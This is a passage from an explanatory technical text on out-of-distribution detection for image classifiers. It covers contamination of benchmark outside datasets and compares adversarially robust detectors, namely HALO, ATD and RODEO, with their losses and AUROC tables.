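Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 standard combinations of image classifier and outside dataset, including several with MNIST. It flagged only one, a CIFAR-100 network given CIFAR-10 photographs, and it did so because the pair is difficult, not because of a mistake. The jump from 32.6% to 91.1% is therefore no reason to distrust published results on digits and photographs.

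Image benchmarks do have a different problem, mentioned earlier for ImageNet-O, in that some of the outside test images show objects from trained classes. Balachandran reports that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found such objects in more than half the images in some of the outside datasets commonly used with ImageNet. To avoid this, they built NINCO and checked its images by hand.

Suppose a fifth of the outside images actually show trained classes and look like any other familiar image. A perfect detector accepts 95% of these images at the usual threshold, so its reported false-positive rate is 19% instead of 0%, and its AUROC is 90% instead of 100%. A detector that wrongly rejected these images would score better, so the benchmark could rank the worse detector higher.

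Park and colleagues report that, for the CIFAR tests, OpenOOD removes 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the far datasets. But STL-10, one of the outside datasets in Balachandran's audit, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Most STL-10 images therefore have a correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that rejects them is responding to their appearance and may discard correct answers.

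### Detectors that resist attacks

An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image so that a detector accepts it, or a familiar one so that the detector rejects it. Earlier methods often protected against only one of these attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed HALO to protect against both while keeping good performance on unaltered images.

HALO extends outlier exposure. Write f(x) for the network's list of probabilities, KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such lists, and δ for a change within the perturbation budget. The loss for a familiar image x with label y is

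L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + a helper term,

and the loss for an outside image x′ is

KL(f(x′), uniform) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ)).

The first term in each trains the classifier to give the correct label for an unaltered familiar image and equal probabilities for an unaltered outside one. The second penalises any change in output that an attack could cause, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The helper term counteracts the tendency of robust training to lower accuracy on unaltered images by keeping outputs constant too far from each training image.

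Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared HALO with other methods on CIFAR-10, using an attack budget of 8/255. One of the other methods, ATD, comes from *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* and trains a separate detector on a robust network's features. The table gives AUROCs for unaltered images and for attacks on familiar and outside images at once.

| Method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, both attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
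|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.4% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| ATD | 99.6% | 95.5% | 80.1% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 92.3% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 48.9% |

Ordinary outlier exposure gives no protection, because the attack reverses the order of nearly every pair. When both kinds of image were attacked, HALO did best of the compared methods on five of the six outside datasets. The exception was MNIST, where ATD did much better. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's training made it fit this simple dataset too closely.

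HALO's 48.9% on CIFAR-100 is still no better than guessing. When the attacker could alter only the outside images, HALO's AUROC was 67.5%. Its resistance also leaves it about 7 points below outlier exposure on unaltered images, for both MNIST and CIFAR-100.

In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) argue that the outside images used in training should be varied and close to the familiar ones without belonging to the same classes. A one-dimensional example shows why closeness matters. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and the unfamiliar inputs in the test follow one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. If training uses outside examples centred at 2, the best boundary is at 1 and the detector misses 16% of the unfamiliar inputs. If it uses examples centred at 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the detector misses 84%.

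To generate suitable images, RODEO first finds words related to a familiar class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a real training image and has an image generator remove the noise while CLIP steers the result towards one of the new descriptions. A filter discards results that still match the original class too well. Finally, adversarial training teaches the network to put the generated images in an extra class, even when an attack has altered them.

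Mirzaei and colleagues compared these images with other choices in a test where one class counts as familiar and all others as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC averaged over each dataset's classes.

| Outside images used in training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% | 15.2% | 60.1% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% | 90.0% | 42.8% |
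| Generated by RODEO | 87.4% | 70.2% | 99.4% | 94.6% |

The generated images more than doubled the AUROC under attack for the digits, because photographs are a poor substitute for shapes that almost look like digits. They added less than a point for CIFAR-10, where ImageNet already supplies similar photographs.

The same pattern appears when whole datasets count as familiar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, RODEO's AUROC under attack was 69.5%, hardly different from ATD's 69.1%. With CIFAR-100, RODEO's was 64.7% and ATD's was 54.8%. The paper describes these figures as averages over several outside datasets, including MNIST, so they can't be compared directly with HALO's results on CIFAR-100 alone.
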